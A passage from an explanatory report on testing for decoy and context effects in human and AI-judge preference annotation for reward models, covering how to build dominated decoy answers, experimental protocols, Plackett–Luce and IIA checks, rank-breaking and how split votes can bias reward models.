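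AI judges are much cheaper. Rajput and colleagues paid $6.79 for 284,463 calls to Jev. Their texts were short, and judging long chatbot answers would cost more. With an AI judge, the main expense may be writing enough good prompts and decoys.

### A complete protocol

The following plan uses the mirrored design to look for a shift of five points each way.

1. Choose 450 prompts, each with two answers that annotators in an earlier round considered close. Write a worse copy of each answer, and have separate annotators compare it with the original and the rival. The original should win easily, while the rival should not.
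2. Run a pilot with 50 other prompts. Check that few people choose the decoys and estimate how strongly judgments by the same annotator are correlated. Leave the pilot data out of the final analysis.
3. Register the sample size, the exclusion rules and a two-sided test of the target's relative share, averaged over the two triples. State that a value above 50% means attraction and a value below 50% means repulsion. Register the regularity sums for targets and competitors as a second test.
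4. Recruit 90 annotators and give each of them 20 prompts, ten with $D_A$ and ten with $D_B$. Randomly assign four annotators to each prompt, two for each decoy, and never show anyone the same prompt twice.
5. Use each of the six orders 150 times in each group, assign the answer labels at random, and mix the test queries with ordinary work. Ask only for the best answer, and record everything that was on the screen.
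6. To find out which decoy is responsible for any effect, have two more annotators per prompt judge A and B alone. This adds 900 pairwise comparisons.
7. Compute the relative share separately for each triple and then average the two. Use a model that allows for differences between annotators and between prompts, and report an interval as well as a p-value or Bayes factor.
8. Add up the targets' absolute shares, then the competitors'. With this sample, the test has 80% power to detect a violation of regularity only if the targets average about 55% of all choices, so a smaller sum does not show that regularity holds.
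9. Test any AI judge separately on the same prompts, using both decoys and all six orders, which makes 5,400 queries. Repeat some of them to measure random variation, and treat each prompt as one observation.
10. If an effect appears, repeat the test with new prompts and decoys, and check rival explanations before changing the reward model.

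## How can a dominated response be built and inserted on purpose?

To build a decoy, a developer copies the target and adds one fault. The fault must be noticeable when annotators compare the copy with the original, but it must not make the copy clearly worse than the competitor.

A dominated option is easy to build for consumer goods. Huber and colleagues described each beer with only a price and a quality rating, so they could check in advance that the decoy was worse than the target but cheaper than the competitor. A written answer has no fixed list of attributes to compare. If a developer makes a decoy by deleting a paragraph from an answer, some annotators will prefer the decoy because it is shorter. Even surveys that describe options with numbers have this problem. If a survey gives prices but not quality, people may take a high price as a sign of quality and choose the option the researchers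 considered worse.

Rath and colleagues distinguish two definitions of a decoy. The attribute-based definition requires that the decoy be no better than the target on any attribute, but better than the competitor on at least one. The item-based definition, which they trace to Huber and colleagues, looks only at choices between whole options:

$$P(T\mid T,D)\gg 0.5,\qquad P(C\mid C,D)\approx 0.5.$$

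People choose the target over the decoy far more than half the time, but split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy.

An option can meet the attribute-based definition but fail the item-based one. Suppose people have to pick the largest rectangle. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is wider than the competitor, but its area is 40, while the other two have areas of 50. Anyone who judges area correctly will reject the decoy when comparing it with either of the others. Annotators who judge answers by overall quality could also reject a damaged copy against both other answers, so a developer needs to test each kind of decoy on people.

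### Does unequal dominance matter?

Rath and colleagues explain the attraction effect by counting pairwise wins. The target and the competitor tie, and the target beats the decoy. If the competitor doesn't beat the decoy, the target leads by one win to none. If the competitor also beats the decoy, each has one win and the decoy gives the target no advantage.

They tested this with two kinds of shape. Students first judged pairs, and chose the better shape more often in target–decoy pairs than in competitor–decoy pairs, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. Other students then chose from three shapes arranged in a triangle. The target's share relative to the competitor was 53.7% with stars and 50.0% with rectangles, so the attraction effect appeared only with stars, which had the larger gap in the pair judgments.

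Two kinds of shape are not much evidence for a general rule, especially since the tasks differed. Students looked for the rectangle with the largest area and the star that needed the least sand to fill it out to a square. In a later experiment, the gap for rectangles shrank to two points and was not significant. The results are a good reason to test decoys in pairs first, but they don't show how large the gap has to be.

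A disagreement about films bears more directly on written answers. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues found no attraction effect when people chose between films, and concluded that the effect needs stylised options with objectively defined attributes. Their decoys were rated at least three points below both the target and the competitor on a seven-point scale. Rath and colleagues suggest that these decoys failed because they were clearly worse than both films. If so, decoys that lose to the target but not to the competitor might produce an effect with prose, but if Trendl and colleagues are right, even those may do nothing. Testing such decoys with films would decide between the two explanations, but Rath and colleagues did not run that experiment.

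### Where to place the decoy

In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) tested decoys of almost every kind. The 189 people in the analysis first estimated the monthly rents of houses from photographs, as a measure of how good they thought each house was. They then ranked three houses by value for money. One was modest and cheap, one was better and more expensive, and the third, the decoy, could have any of ten quality levels and any of ten prices.

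Adding a third house that was worse than one of the others on both price and quality shifted choices towards the house it resembled, while adding one that was better on both shifted choices away from the house it resembled. The shifts averaged about 3 to 5%. More extreme decoys seemed to have more influence, although Huber and colleagues had found no such difference.

If annotators prefer the damaged copy, perhaps because the fault makes it easier to read, the copy may push them away from the target. The developer would then record a repulsion effect when the real problem was a badly made decoy.

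The experiment also shows why ratings are a poor way to find near-tied answers. Dumbalska and colleagues used each person's own estimates to match the two main houses for value, but people still preferred the more expensive one about 70% of the time. Two answers with the same average score may be just as far from a tie when annotators choose between them.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for six quick lunches to make at work, with the preparation time for each. Answer A lists six lunches but gives preparation times for only two of them. Answer B lists only four lunches but gives a time for each. $D_A$ and $D_B$ are worse copies of A and B, respectively.

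| Answer | Text | Different lunches | Lines with a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tuna wrap (5 min); baked potato with beans (10 min); hummus sandwich; couscous with peas; cheese bagel; noodles with spinach | 6 | 2 of 6 |
| B | Tuna wrap (5 min); baked potato with beans (10 min); hummus sandwich (4 min); couscous with peas (6 min) | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| $D_A$ | Tuna wrap (quick); baked potato with beans (quick); hummus sandwich; couscous with peas; cheese bagel; noodles with spinach | 6 | 0 of 6 |
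| $D_B$ | Tuna wrap (5 min); baked potato with beans (10 min); hummus sandwich (4 min); tuna wrap again (5 min) | 3 | 4 of 4 |

The developer first finds a pair of answers like A and B, each better than the other on something annotators can count. The four lunches in B also appear in A, so annotators can't choose between them based on a dislike of couscous. New annotators then choose between A and B, and the developer keeps the pair if the vote is close.

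To make $D_A$, the developer copies A and worsens only the preparation times, where A is already weaker than B. $D_A$ still has six lunches, so it keeps A's advantage over B. Deleting lunches instead would remove that advantage, and B would beat the copy more often. The 1982 decoys also helped the target more when they were worse on the target's weaker attribute. By the same rule, $D_B$ copies B but repeats a lunch, because B's weakness is its short list.

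Each copy has the same order and tone as its original and is almost the same length. A short program can count the lunches and times to confirm that the developer changed only what was intended. An omission or repetition is also safer than a false statement, particularly for medical questions, because an annotator might believe the false statement or miss it.

The last step is to test the decoys in pairs, using annotators who won't take part in the main experiment. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

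| Comparison | Share choosing the original answer |
|---|---|
| A against $D_A$ | 97% |
| B against $D_A$ | 64% |
| B against $D_B$ | 96% |
| A against $D_B$ | 61% |

Both decoys pass. Since A and B tie and $D_A$ is worse than A, B should beat $D_A$ somewhat more than half the time, so 64% is acceptable. If B had won 92% of the time, $D_A$ would be a poor answer overall, like the films, and the developer could improve it by restoring one of the times. If A had beaten $D_A$ only 80% of the time, the fault would be too hard to notice, or some annotators would not care about it. It is reasonable to keep decoys that lose to the target at least 95% of the time and to the competitor at most two thirds of the time. These thresholds are a judgment, since the experiments with shapes and houses don't supply any for text.

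A model from Dumbalska and colleagues suggests how $D_A$ might help A. In the model, people judge each attribute against the average of the options in front of them. An attribute with value $v$ contributes

$$u=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v-\bar v-c)/s}},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average, $c$ is a bias and $s$ controls how steeply the curve rises. A and B have two and four preparation times, an average of three. Adding $D_A$, which has none, lowers the average to two. With $c=0$ and $s=1$, the contribution of A's times rises from 0.27 to 0.50 and that of B's from 0.73 to 0.88. A gains more because the curve is steepest near the average. $D_A$ also raises the average number of lunches slightly, but this costs the two answers about the same. The model fitted the choices of houses closely, as did some similar models, but nobody has fitted it to choices between written answers.

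### Making hundreds of decoys

Tripathi and colleagues built the IFEval-TweakSet data set to test AI judges, and it is a useful template for making decoys in bulk. It has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that follows all three instructions and others that break one, two or three of them. In one prompt, the task is to write a camera advertisement that has up to four words in capitals, is enclosed in double quotation marks and includes the keyword "innovative".

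These graded answers would need changes to work as decoys. A decoy should be an edited copy of the target, but the data set's worse answers are new texts, so the camera advertisements differ in their selling points as well as their formatting. The developer also has to choose the broken instruction with the competitor in mind. If A and B both follow an instruction and only the copy breaks it, the copy is likely to lose clearly to both. The developer should instead start with two answers that each fall short on a different instruction, as A and B do in the lunch example, and make the target's shortfall worse in the copy.

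Finally, the developer should run the checks on the text as annotators will see it. The paper prints all its camera advertisements in quotation marks, including the one that is supposed to break every instruction, so a reader can't see that it breaks the instruction about quotation marks.

The decoy has to keep the original's style because a change in style can hide the fault. When Tripathi and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive, two large AI judges became much less accurate at picking the better one in pairwise comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. A language model that writes decoys may also change the tone, so someone should compare a sample of the decoys with their originals line by line.

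A developer could also use the grades to test whether a worse fault has more influence, by making a mild version of $D_A$ with one preparation time and a severe version with none. If the severe version has more influence, that fits the map of houses. If it has less, annotators may be treating it as just a bad answer. Mild and severe faults should each be equally common in copies of A and copies of B. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* explains that when good and bad third options cluster near different targets, an attraction effect can look like a general effect of the third option's quality.

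Testing the decoys in pairs, with every decoy compared once with each original answer, adds 1,800 judgments to the previous section's plan of 450 prompts with two decoys each. This is enough data to estimate how the whole set performs to within about five percentage points, but not to judge any single decoy. An average of 64% against the competitor could include some decoys that almost everyone rejects and others that almost everyone accepts. Collecting ten or more judgments per comparison in the 50-prompt pilot would show how much the decoys vary.

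### Decoys and attention checks

Health researchers often use dominated options to check whether people are paying attention. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical treatments or services described by a few attributes. A dominance test is an extra question in which one option is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on at least one. For example, *Informing a target product profile for rapid tests* asked African healthcare workers to choose between hypothetical hepatitis B tests. It included a question in which one test was better on all four attributes, and classed people who chose the other test as "non-rational".

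In most surveys, some people fail these tests. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people chose the worse option. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of students in each of four groups did. The 2026 Healthcare Economist blog post *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* cites a higher figure of about 10–20% from Johnson and colleagues.

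A failure is weak evidence against a respondent. One of the eight people chose the more expensive option and explained that it "costs less", which looks like a misreading. Others may care about something the survey left out. Ordinary variation in choices also produces failures. If two options' scores differ by 3, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the worse one 4.7% of the time.

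Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, warn that removing such answers can discard valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. According to *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, there is no standard for how many failed checks make a person's data unacceptable. Developers can give each annotator several checks and report the results with and without those who fail. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 9% of the 161 responses failed such a test, and excluding them made no difference to the estimates.

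An attention check works best when the wrong answer is bad by any standard, whereas a decoy should be clearly worse than only the target. $D_A$ would therefore make a poor attention check, because an annotator who chooses it over B may want six lunches. An answer about how to clean a microwave would be a much better check, but it would be useless as a decoy because it is clearly worse than B as well as the target.

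*The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions* used both attention checks and decoy trials in one experiment with gambles. Participants chose correctly in 88.5% of the attention checks, in which one gamble was much better than the others. In the decoy trials, they chose the decoy only about 1% of the time, which shows that they could tell it was inferior. They chose the target 57.3% of the time and the competitor 40.8%. This gap is the evidence for a decoy effect, since people had split almost evenly between the two without a decoy.

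Training annotators can also interfere with the test. *Guidance or Misdirection?* describes research in which practice questions anchored people on the attribute values they saw first. If the instructions used missing preparation times as their example of a bad answer, annotators might give preparation times more weight and favour B. Practice questions should use faults that don't appear in the experiment.

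### Costs and safeguards

A decoy that is almost as good as the target will take votes from it, which can hide an attraction effect. The pairwise test should catch most such decoys, and the pilot will show how often annotators choose the rest. The decoy could also be removed before the vote. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* describes an experiment in which people studied three gambles for eight seconds, then had two seconds to choose between two of them after the third disappeared. An annotation page could do the same with answers, but allow far more time. If it removed one of the three at random, people would have to read all of them, but only a third of the queries would then compare A with B. A removed answer may also have less influence than one still on the screen.

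Annotators who see a near-copy in every query will soon guess its purpose. They may then ignore the copy, or choose the answer it resembles because they think the developer wants them to. Mixing in ordinary tasks helps, but the faults should vary too. *Attraction to similar options* varied the amounts and probabilities slightly from trial to trial so that people couldn't memorise their choices. A developer can likewise use missing times in one query, a repeated item in another and an unfinished table in a third. Some ordinary triples should also contain two similar answers of equal quality. At the end, the developer can ask annotators what they thought the experiment was about and check whether those who guessed correctly chose differently.

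Decoy queries also use up labels that could have gone towards training. Annotators quickly learn to reject $D_A$, which the developer already knew was worse than A. The pilot limits this loss because a developer can abandon a type of decoy that fails in 50 prompts before paying for 450. Testing prompts already due for pairwise labelling saves more labels, since the project needs the A–B comparisons anyway.

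The most serious risk is that decoys end up in the training data. If annotators choose the decoy in 3% of 1,800 triples, the data would include 54 votes for an answer the developer damaged on purpose. Splitting each vote into pairwise comparisons would produce 108 training examples in which the damaged answer wins. Correct votes can also do harm. As the steady group showed, a Bradley–Terry fit can score A above B because A easily beats a poor copy, even though A and B tie. Mirrored decoys pull the scores in opposite directions, but the errors cancel only if the decoys are equally bad and equally common.

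The simplest safeguard is to keep every prompt used in the experiment out of the training data for both the reward model and the chatbot. This excludes 450 prompts, under 1% of the total in a project with 50,000 queries if each query has its own prompt. Each decoy should carry a permanent label from the moment someone writes it, because a software search for near-duplicates would also find the good original, without showing which of the two was the decoy. Before training, the developer can search the final data set for the exact text of every decoy. If the developer publishes the data, it should include the labels so that other developers can leave the decoys out too.

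## How can rankings be checked against the Plackett–Luce model?

Plackett–Luce can exactly reproduce the first choices from any single triple, whether or not there is a decoy effect. In the Fahrenheit example, the swayed group chose the good long answer (A) 58% of the time, the short one (B) 40% and the padded one (D) 2%. If each answer's score is the logarithm of its share, the formula returns these same percentages. It fits the steady group's 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% equally well. The fit is exact because three shares that add up to 100% have only two free values, and the model has two free score differences to match them. First choices from a single triple therefore cannot provide evidence against the model, however many people vote.

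Full rankings are harder for the Plackett–Luce model to fit, because three answers have six possible orders and the model has only two score differences to match five free proportions. But everyone who gave a ranking saw D, so to measure D's effect, a developer also needs judgments from people who saw A and B alone or with a different third answer.

### First choices from different sets

IIA requires the log-odds of choosing A over B to be the same in every set that contains both. Suppose $n_A$ and $n_B$ people choose A and B from the pair, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ choose them from the triple. If each person judges once, the test statistic is

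$$z=\frac{\ln(m_A/m_B)-\ln(n_A/n_B)}{\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B+1/m_A+1/m_B}}.$$

With 400 people per set, the pair might split 200–200 and the triple 232–160, with 8 votes for D. The log-odds are 0 and 0.372, the standard error of their difference is 0.143, and $z$ is 2.59. This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so it is evidence against IIA. The same formula works for the two triples of the mirrored design.

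The Hausman–McFadden test, which economists developed for data such as commuters' choices of transport, uses the same idea. It compares two estimates of the same scores. The manual for Stata's *hausman* command explains the general logic: one estimate is known to be consistent, meaning that it approaches the right value as the data grow, while the other is more precise if the assumption under test holds. In the example, the pair alone gives an estimate of 0 with variance 0.0100. Pooling the pair and the triple gives 0.181 with variance 0.0051. The statistic is

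$$H=\frac{(0.181-0)^2}{0.0100-0.0051}\approx 6.7,$$

which is the square of 2.59, so here the two tests are equivalent. The manual also warns against using the command on clustered data. Annotation data are clustered whenever one person judges many prompts, so a developer would need a version that allows for this.

The usual Hausman–McFadden test doesn't require new queries because the analyst makes the smaller set by deleting one option, and everyone who chose it, from existing data. This can't reveal a decoy effect in a single triple. Deleting the 8 votes for D leaves 232–160, so the estimated difference between A and B doesn't change. With a reward model that scores answers to many prompts, deleting options can change the estimates, but the change could be due to the model leaving out something annotators care about rather than to a decoy effect.

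Tests of this kind have also been unreliable. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews simulations in which the standard tests often rejected IIA for data that satisfied it, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it for data that didn't. An older, simpler test compares a pair directly with a triple. Luce considered it in his 1959 book and calculated that it would take thousands of choices, which is in line with the 1,560 per group needed to detect a five-point shift.

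### The order of A and B in full rankings

Comparing first choices has another weakness: differences in taste can violate IIA even if nobody is subject to a decoy effect. Full rankings largely solve this problem. If annotators rank answers by the same preferences they use to choose between two, then

$$P(A\text{ above }B\mid \{A,B,D\})=P(A\mid\{A,B\}).$$

This holds for Plackett–Luce and every other random-utility model, because each is a distribution over rankings and adding D to a ranking doesn't change the order of A and B.

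The steady group's first choices violate IIA, but 80% of its members rank B above D in the triple, the same share that choose B over D in the pair. In the swayed group, 58% rank A first, so at least 58% rank A above B, while 50% choose A over B in the pair, and differences in taste cannot explain this gap.

Rankings also help detect decoy effects too weak to violate regularity. In an earlier example, A and B tied as a pair, and adding D split the choices 48/40/12 among A, B and D. First choices alone could not show whether D had influenced anyone. Suppose the 12 people who chose D also say which of the other two they prefer. If two prefer A and ten prefer B, A and B tie again at 50 each, and differences in taste can explain the result. If they split six and six, A leads B by 54 to 46 instead of tying, which in a large enough sample would rule out every random-utility model.

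Ranking three answers takes only one more click than choosing the best one. The developer should ask for the best answer first, then for the better of the other two, so that first choices stay comparable with those from other queries. The mirrored design avoids comparing rankings with simple choices, because everyone ranks three answers.

The developer has to count every ranking, including those that don't put D last. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and D, Plackett–Luce predicts that A will beat B 73.1% of the time. Among rankings with D last, however, it predicts only

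$$\frac{e^{r_A}+e^{r_D}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2e^{r_D}}=69.3\%.$$

A developer who dropped the other rankings as careless would find a four-point gap with no decoy effect behind it.

### A against B after D comes first

Rankings that put D first are different. Under Plackett–Luce, the next choice is an ordinary choice between A and B:

$$P(A\text{ second}\mid D\text{ first})=P(A\mid\{A,B\}).$$

With the same scores, A should come second in 73.1% of these rankings.

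The check works poorly for decoys because few people rank a good decoy first. If 2% do, 900 rankings provide 18 observations, and the margin of error around an even split is about 23 percentage points. People who rank a padded answer first may like long answers more than most people do, so they could favour A even if D had no influence on them. The check works better when the third answer is about as good as the other two and many people rank it first.

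If D stays on the screen after an annotator has ranked it, it could still influence the choice between A and B. To test this, a developer could randomly assign half of the annotators to a page that removes each answer once it has been ranked, then compare their second choices with those of the other half.

### First and later places in the ranking

Plackett–Luce uses the same scores at every stage of a ranking, so a developer can check it by estimating scores from the first choices and again from the later ones, then comparing the two sets. Economists call the model the rank-ordered logit and, according to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, marketing researchers call it the exploded logit. In *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, Hausman and Ruud (1987) developed tests of whether it fits consumers' rankings, including cases where the amount of noise varies.

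Fatigue should shrink all the later score differences. If A, B and D have scores of 2, 1 and 0, people who rank A first should put B ahead of D 73% of the time, and people who rank B first should put A ahead of D 88% of the time. If tired annotators respond half as strongly to differences in quality, these figures fall to 62% and 73%.

The steady group fails the check in another way. Its first choices imply that A and B should each beat D for second place 98% of the time. A does so among people who rank B first, but B beats D only 62% of the time among people who rank A first, because many of them like long answers and put D second. No one in this group is tired or influenced by a decoy, so a failed check is not evidence of fatigue or a decoy effect.

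Nagpal (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about mixed populations in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*. He shows that Plackett–Luce has the same form as the Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. The Cox model assumes that one patient's risk of dying stays a fixed multiple of another's. Nagpal warns that the matching assumption about preferences is likely to fail on polarizing topics, where annotators differ most.

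The check can also miss a decoy effect. Suppose that whenever D is shown, annotators rank all three answers exactly as Plackett–Luce predicts from first-choice shares of 58%, 40% and 2%. The scores then agree at every stage, even if A and B tie when D is absent.

### Best to worst and worst to best

A developer can also ask half the annotators to name the best answer first and the other half to name the worst first. If fatigue is a problem, the first group's rankings should be noisier at the bottom and the second group's at the top.

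The two sets of rankings can differ even if all annotators are alert and share the same scores. Suppose the worst-first group picks the worst answer with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, then picks the worse of the remaining two by the same rule. If the three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and D has the lowest, D comes last in 70.2% of rankings made from best to worst but in 66.5% of those made from worst to best. Anyone who fits the model therefore has to record the direction. Stata's command for the rank-ordered logit has an option to treat the lowest value as the best, and setting it wrongly can change the sizes of the estimated scores as well as their signs.

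A fairer comparison is how often each procedure ranks one option above another. In this example, both procedures put A above B 73.1% of the time, so a difference in that share would show that the instructions had changed people's judgments. Language models may well show such a difference, since Zhao and colleagues found that asking for the worst answer first changed most of their rankings. But both groups see D, so the comparison can't show D's effect.

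| Check | Can it detect a decoy effect? | What else can make it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| First choices between A and B, with the third answer varied | Yes | Differences in taste |
| Order of A and B in full rankings, with the third answer varied | Yes | A difference between ranking and choosing, if the comparison is with a pair |
| A against B after D comes first, compared with the pair | Rarely, because few people rank a decoy first | Unusual tastes among people who choose D |
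| Scores from first and later places | Not by itself | Fatigue, noise, differences in taste |
| Best to worst against worst to best | No | Fatigue, wording, the model's own asymmetry |

### Splitting rankings into pairs

Rank-breaking turns the ranking A, B, D into three comparisons: A over B, A over D and B over D. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains when this gives consistent estimates under Plackett–Luce. A developer who pairs an answer with one ranked below it must also pair it with every other answer ranked below it, and give those pairs equal weight. Splitting a complete ranking into all its pairs satisfies this rule, as does pairing a first choice with each of the other answers.

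Keeping only the best and worst answers from each ranking breaks the rule. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the resulting pairs make A appear to beat B 86% of the time instead of 73%. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Asking annotators for only the worst answer, then recording that both others beat it, makes A appear to beat B 82% of the time.

The shortcut is especially harmful with a decoy. In the steady group, A and B are at opposite ends of a ranking only when D is in the middle. This happens in 19% of rankings with A first and 1% with B first, so A appears to beat B 19 times out of 20. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the best–worst pairs gives A a 93% chance of beating B, although the two tie and nobody shows a decoy effect.

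A developer can avoid rank-breaking by fitting the full Plackett–Luce formula to the rankings. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both methods converge on the right scores if Plackett–Luce holds and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The full formula is more statistically efficient, meaning it gives more precise estimates from a large sample. Han and Xu also find a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation.

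Splitting short rankings into pairs loses little efficiency. If all the answers are equally good, the variance formulas imply that splitting requires about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision when each ranking has three answers, 6% more when it has four and 14% more when it has nine.

More precise estimates don't help if the model is wrong. Fitting the full formula to the steady group's rankings gives A about a 58.5% chance of beating B, which is slightly further from the true 50% than the 57.5% estimated from pairs.

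### A test with an AI judge

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two methods in training a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ranked three, four or five pictures by how close the robot was to finishing its task. The researchers fitted one reward model to the full rankings, another to the same kind of rankings split into pairs, and a third to separate comparisons of two pictures. They ran each method five times per task.

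| Task | Three pictures: full / split | Four pictures: full / split | Five pictures: full / split | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% | 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% | 39% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% | 38% |

The figures are average success rates after training. Splitting the rankings did better in six of the nine comparisons and the full formula in three. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise the largest gap in favour of the full formula, 26% against 7%. Its p-value was 0.045 before they corrected for multiple comparisons and 0.405 after.

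With only five runs each, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference, but it does suggest that developers shouldn't expect a large gain from the full formula. It doesn't show whether the judge was subject to context effects, because the researchers measured the robot's success and didn't test whether the judge's ordering of two pictures depended on the other pictures in the set.

### Why broad tests need so much data

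A developer might hope to skip planned queries and search existing data for any violation of IIA. Seshadri and Ugander prove that this can require an enormous sample. They add up the sizes of all the choice sets under test and call the total $d$. Even the best possible test needs a number of choices at least proportional to $\sqrt d$ to detect the hardest violations reliably. For every set of two or more drawn from $n$ options,

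$$d=n2^{n-1}-n,$$

so the requirement grows exponentially with the number of options. Going from 20 options to 30 multiplies it by about 39.

A general test of IIA is demanding because it has to detect a huge number of possible violations, including an unusual share for a single option in just one set of 17. A decoy experiment tests for one kind of violation in a few known sets. For one pair and one triple, $d$ is only 5. Seshadri and Ugander's bound is much less demanding for small sets, although it does not guarantee that a test can achieve it.

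In logged annotation data, each prompt also has its own answers, and often only one person judges them. One choice per set isn't enough to tell whether choice probabilities differ between sets, so the analyst has to assume that the reward model correctly links different prompts. Randomly assigning third answers to the same A and B avoids that assumption, but the result covers only the kinds of prompts and decoys in the experiment. Seshadri and Ugander caution that violations in sets of three don't transfer cleanly to problems with many options.

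### What existing data sets can test

Several developers have collected judgments of more than two answers per prompt. In the collections below, however, people did not judge the same two answers both with and without a third, so the two most useful checks are not possible.

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2022, its annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe how the developers then split each ranking into all its pairs. Researchers could compare first and later places using the original rankings, but they could do so with the pairs only if someone had recorded which pairs came from the same ranking.

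*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a release from OpenAI, comes closer to what a decoy test needs. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four answers to up to 20 prompts. These rankings also allow a comparison of first and later places, but each prompt has at most about 20 rankings, so the analyst would have to combine many prompts. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked the favourite answer from the first study and two rewritten versions of it for each of a selection of prompts. Because only one original answer appeared again, no pair of answers occurs in both studies. If the follow-up had included a second original answer, the researchers could have tested whether its position relative to the favourite depended on the other answers.

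Community Alignment is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, who chose one of four answers each time (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. In a separate survey, 15,000 people each saw 20 of 60 prompts, giving about 5,000 choices per prompt. But everyone who saw a prompt chose from the same four answers and didn't rank the other three. For any one prompt, Plackett–Luce therefore fits the choice shares exactly, and none of the checks is possible.

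*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes preference data for an open language model, in which an AI judge scored more than six million answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality. The judge scored each answer separately, so no other answer could influence the score. If a developer used these scores to rank A, B and D, the order of A and B would be the same whatever D was, so the ranking could not reveal a decoy effect. The scores could still serve as a baseline if the developer showed the same judge the same answers in triples and checked whether the order of A and B changed with the third answer.

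Community Alignment's survey could be extended similarly by randomly assigning new participants to see either all four answers to each of its 60 prompts or only three. Both groups would have to be new, because the original participants may differ from people recruited later. The survey's answers are meant to express different values, so removing one would test for context effects in general. A test for decoy effects would require writing a worse version of one of the answers.

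## What else can look like a decoy effect?

A failed consistency check means that people chose differently between A and B in two sets of answers. A decoy may be the reason, but the check can also fail because of differences in taste, the screen layout, careless clicking or how the developer assigned people to the sets. Some of these causes can produce exactly the same pattern as a decoy effect, while others push choices in the opposite direction.

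### Similar answers that split the vote

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu and colleagues imagine three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people love dogs and half love cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of choices when only those two are offered. When "feline" is added, "dog" should keep its 50%, while cat lovers split between "cat" and "feline". Plackett–Luce with equal scores instead predicts a third for each message, wrongly implying that adding a synonym for "cat" makes fewer people choose "dog". This is the bus example with text, where near-equivalents are much more common than in transport.

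The mismatch can make a reward model prefer the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and every query shows two answers of the first kind and one of the second. The majority splits its votes, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Plackett–Luce fits these shares exactly by giving the minority's answer a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}=\ln\frac{4}{3}\approx 0.29.$$

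The fitted model predicts that the minority's answer will beat either of the others 57% of the time, but that answer would win only 40% of the time if the two were compared directly.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple reward model with one score for each kind of answer. The minority's kind gets the higher score whenever the majority's kind makes up a larger share of the answers shown than of the answers chosen. In their simulation, the language model supplying the answers produced the majority's kind 80% of the time. In four-answer queries that include both kinds, the majority's kind makes up 66% of the answers on average but wins only 60% of the votes. With two answers, one of each kind, it makes up 50% and wins 60%, so the reward model correctly scores it higher. Chatbots trained on pairs learned to give the majority's kind of answer, while those trained on larger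 sets learned to give the minority's. A chatbot that already produces mostly popular answers makes the problem worse, because those answers compete with one another.

The researchers also tested a full-sized reward model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, and GPT-4 added some background. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one answer from each model, and each query in the second had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators. Its instructions told it to look for an informative answer in 70% of cases, on average, and a concise answer in the rest. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats.

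The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of 1,000 test pairs. The one trained on sets of four fell below 50%, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. As before, three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the votes get about 23% each, less than the single GPT-3.5 answer's 30%. Under IIA, a GPT-3.5 answer that wins 30% of pairs should win only 12.5% of votes against three GPT-4 answers.

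The experiment shows what a standard fit does with split votes, but not how often real annotators disagree. All the annotators were simulated, and their tastes came from two fixed instructions, so the experiment had a mixture of preferences built in. The researchers report results for only one prompt, although they say that others gave similar results.

Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust. That doesn't help in the 60/40 example if annotators name only the best answer, because the minority's answer still wins 57% of its comparisons. If annotators rank all three answers, the minority's answer wins the correct 40%.

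### Which answer the third one helps

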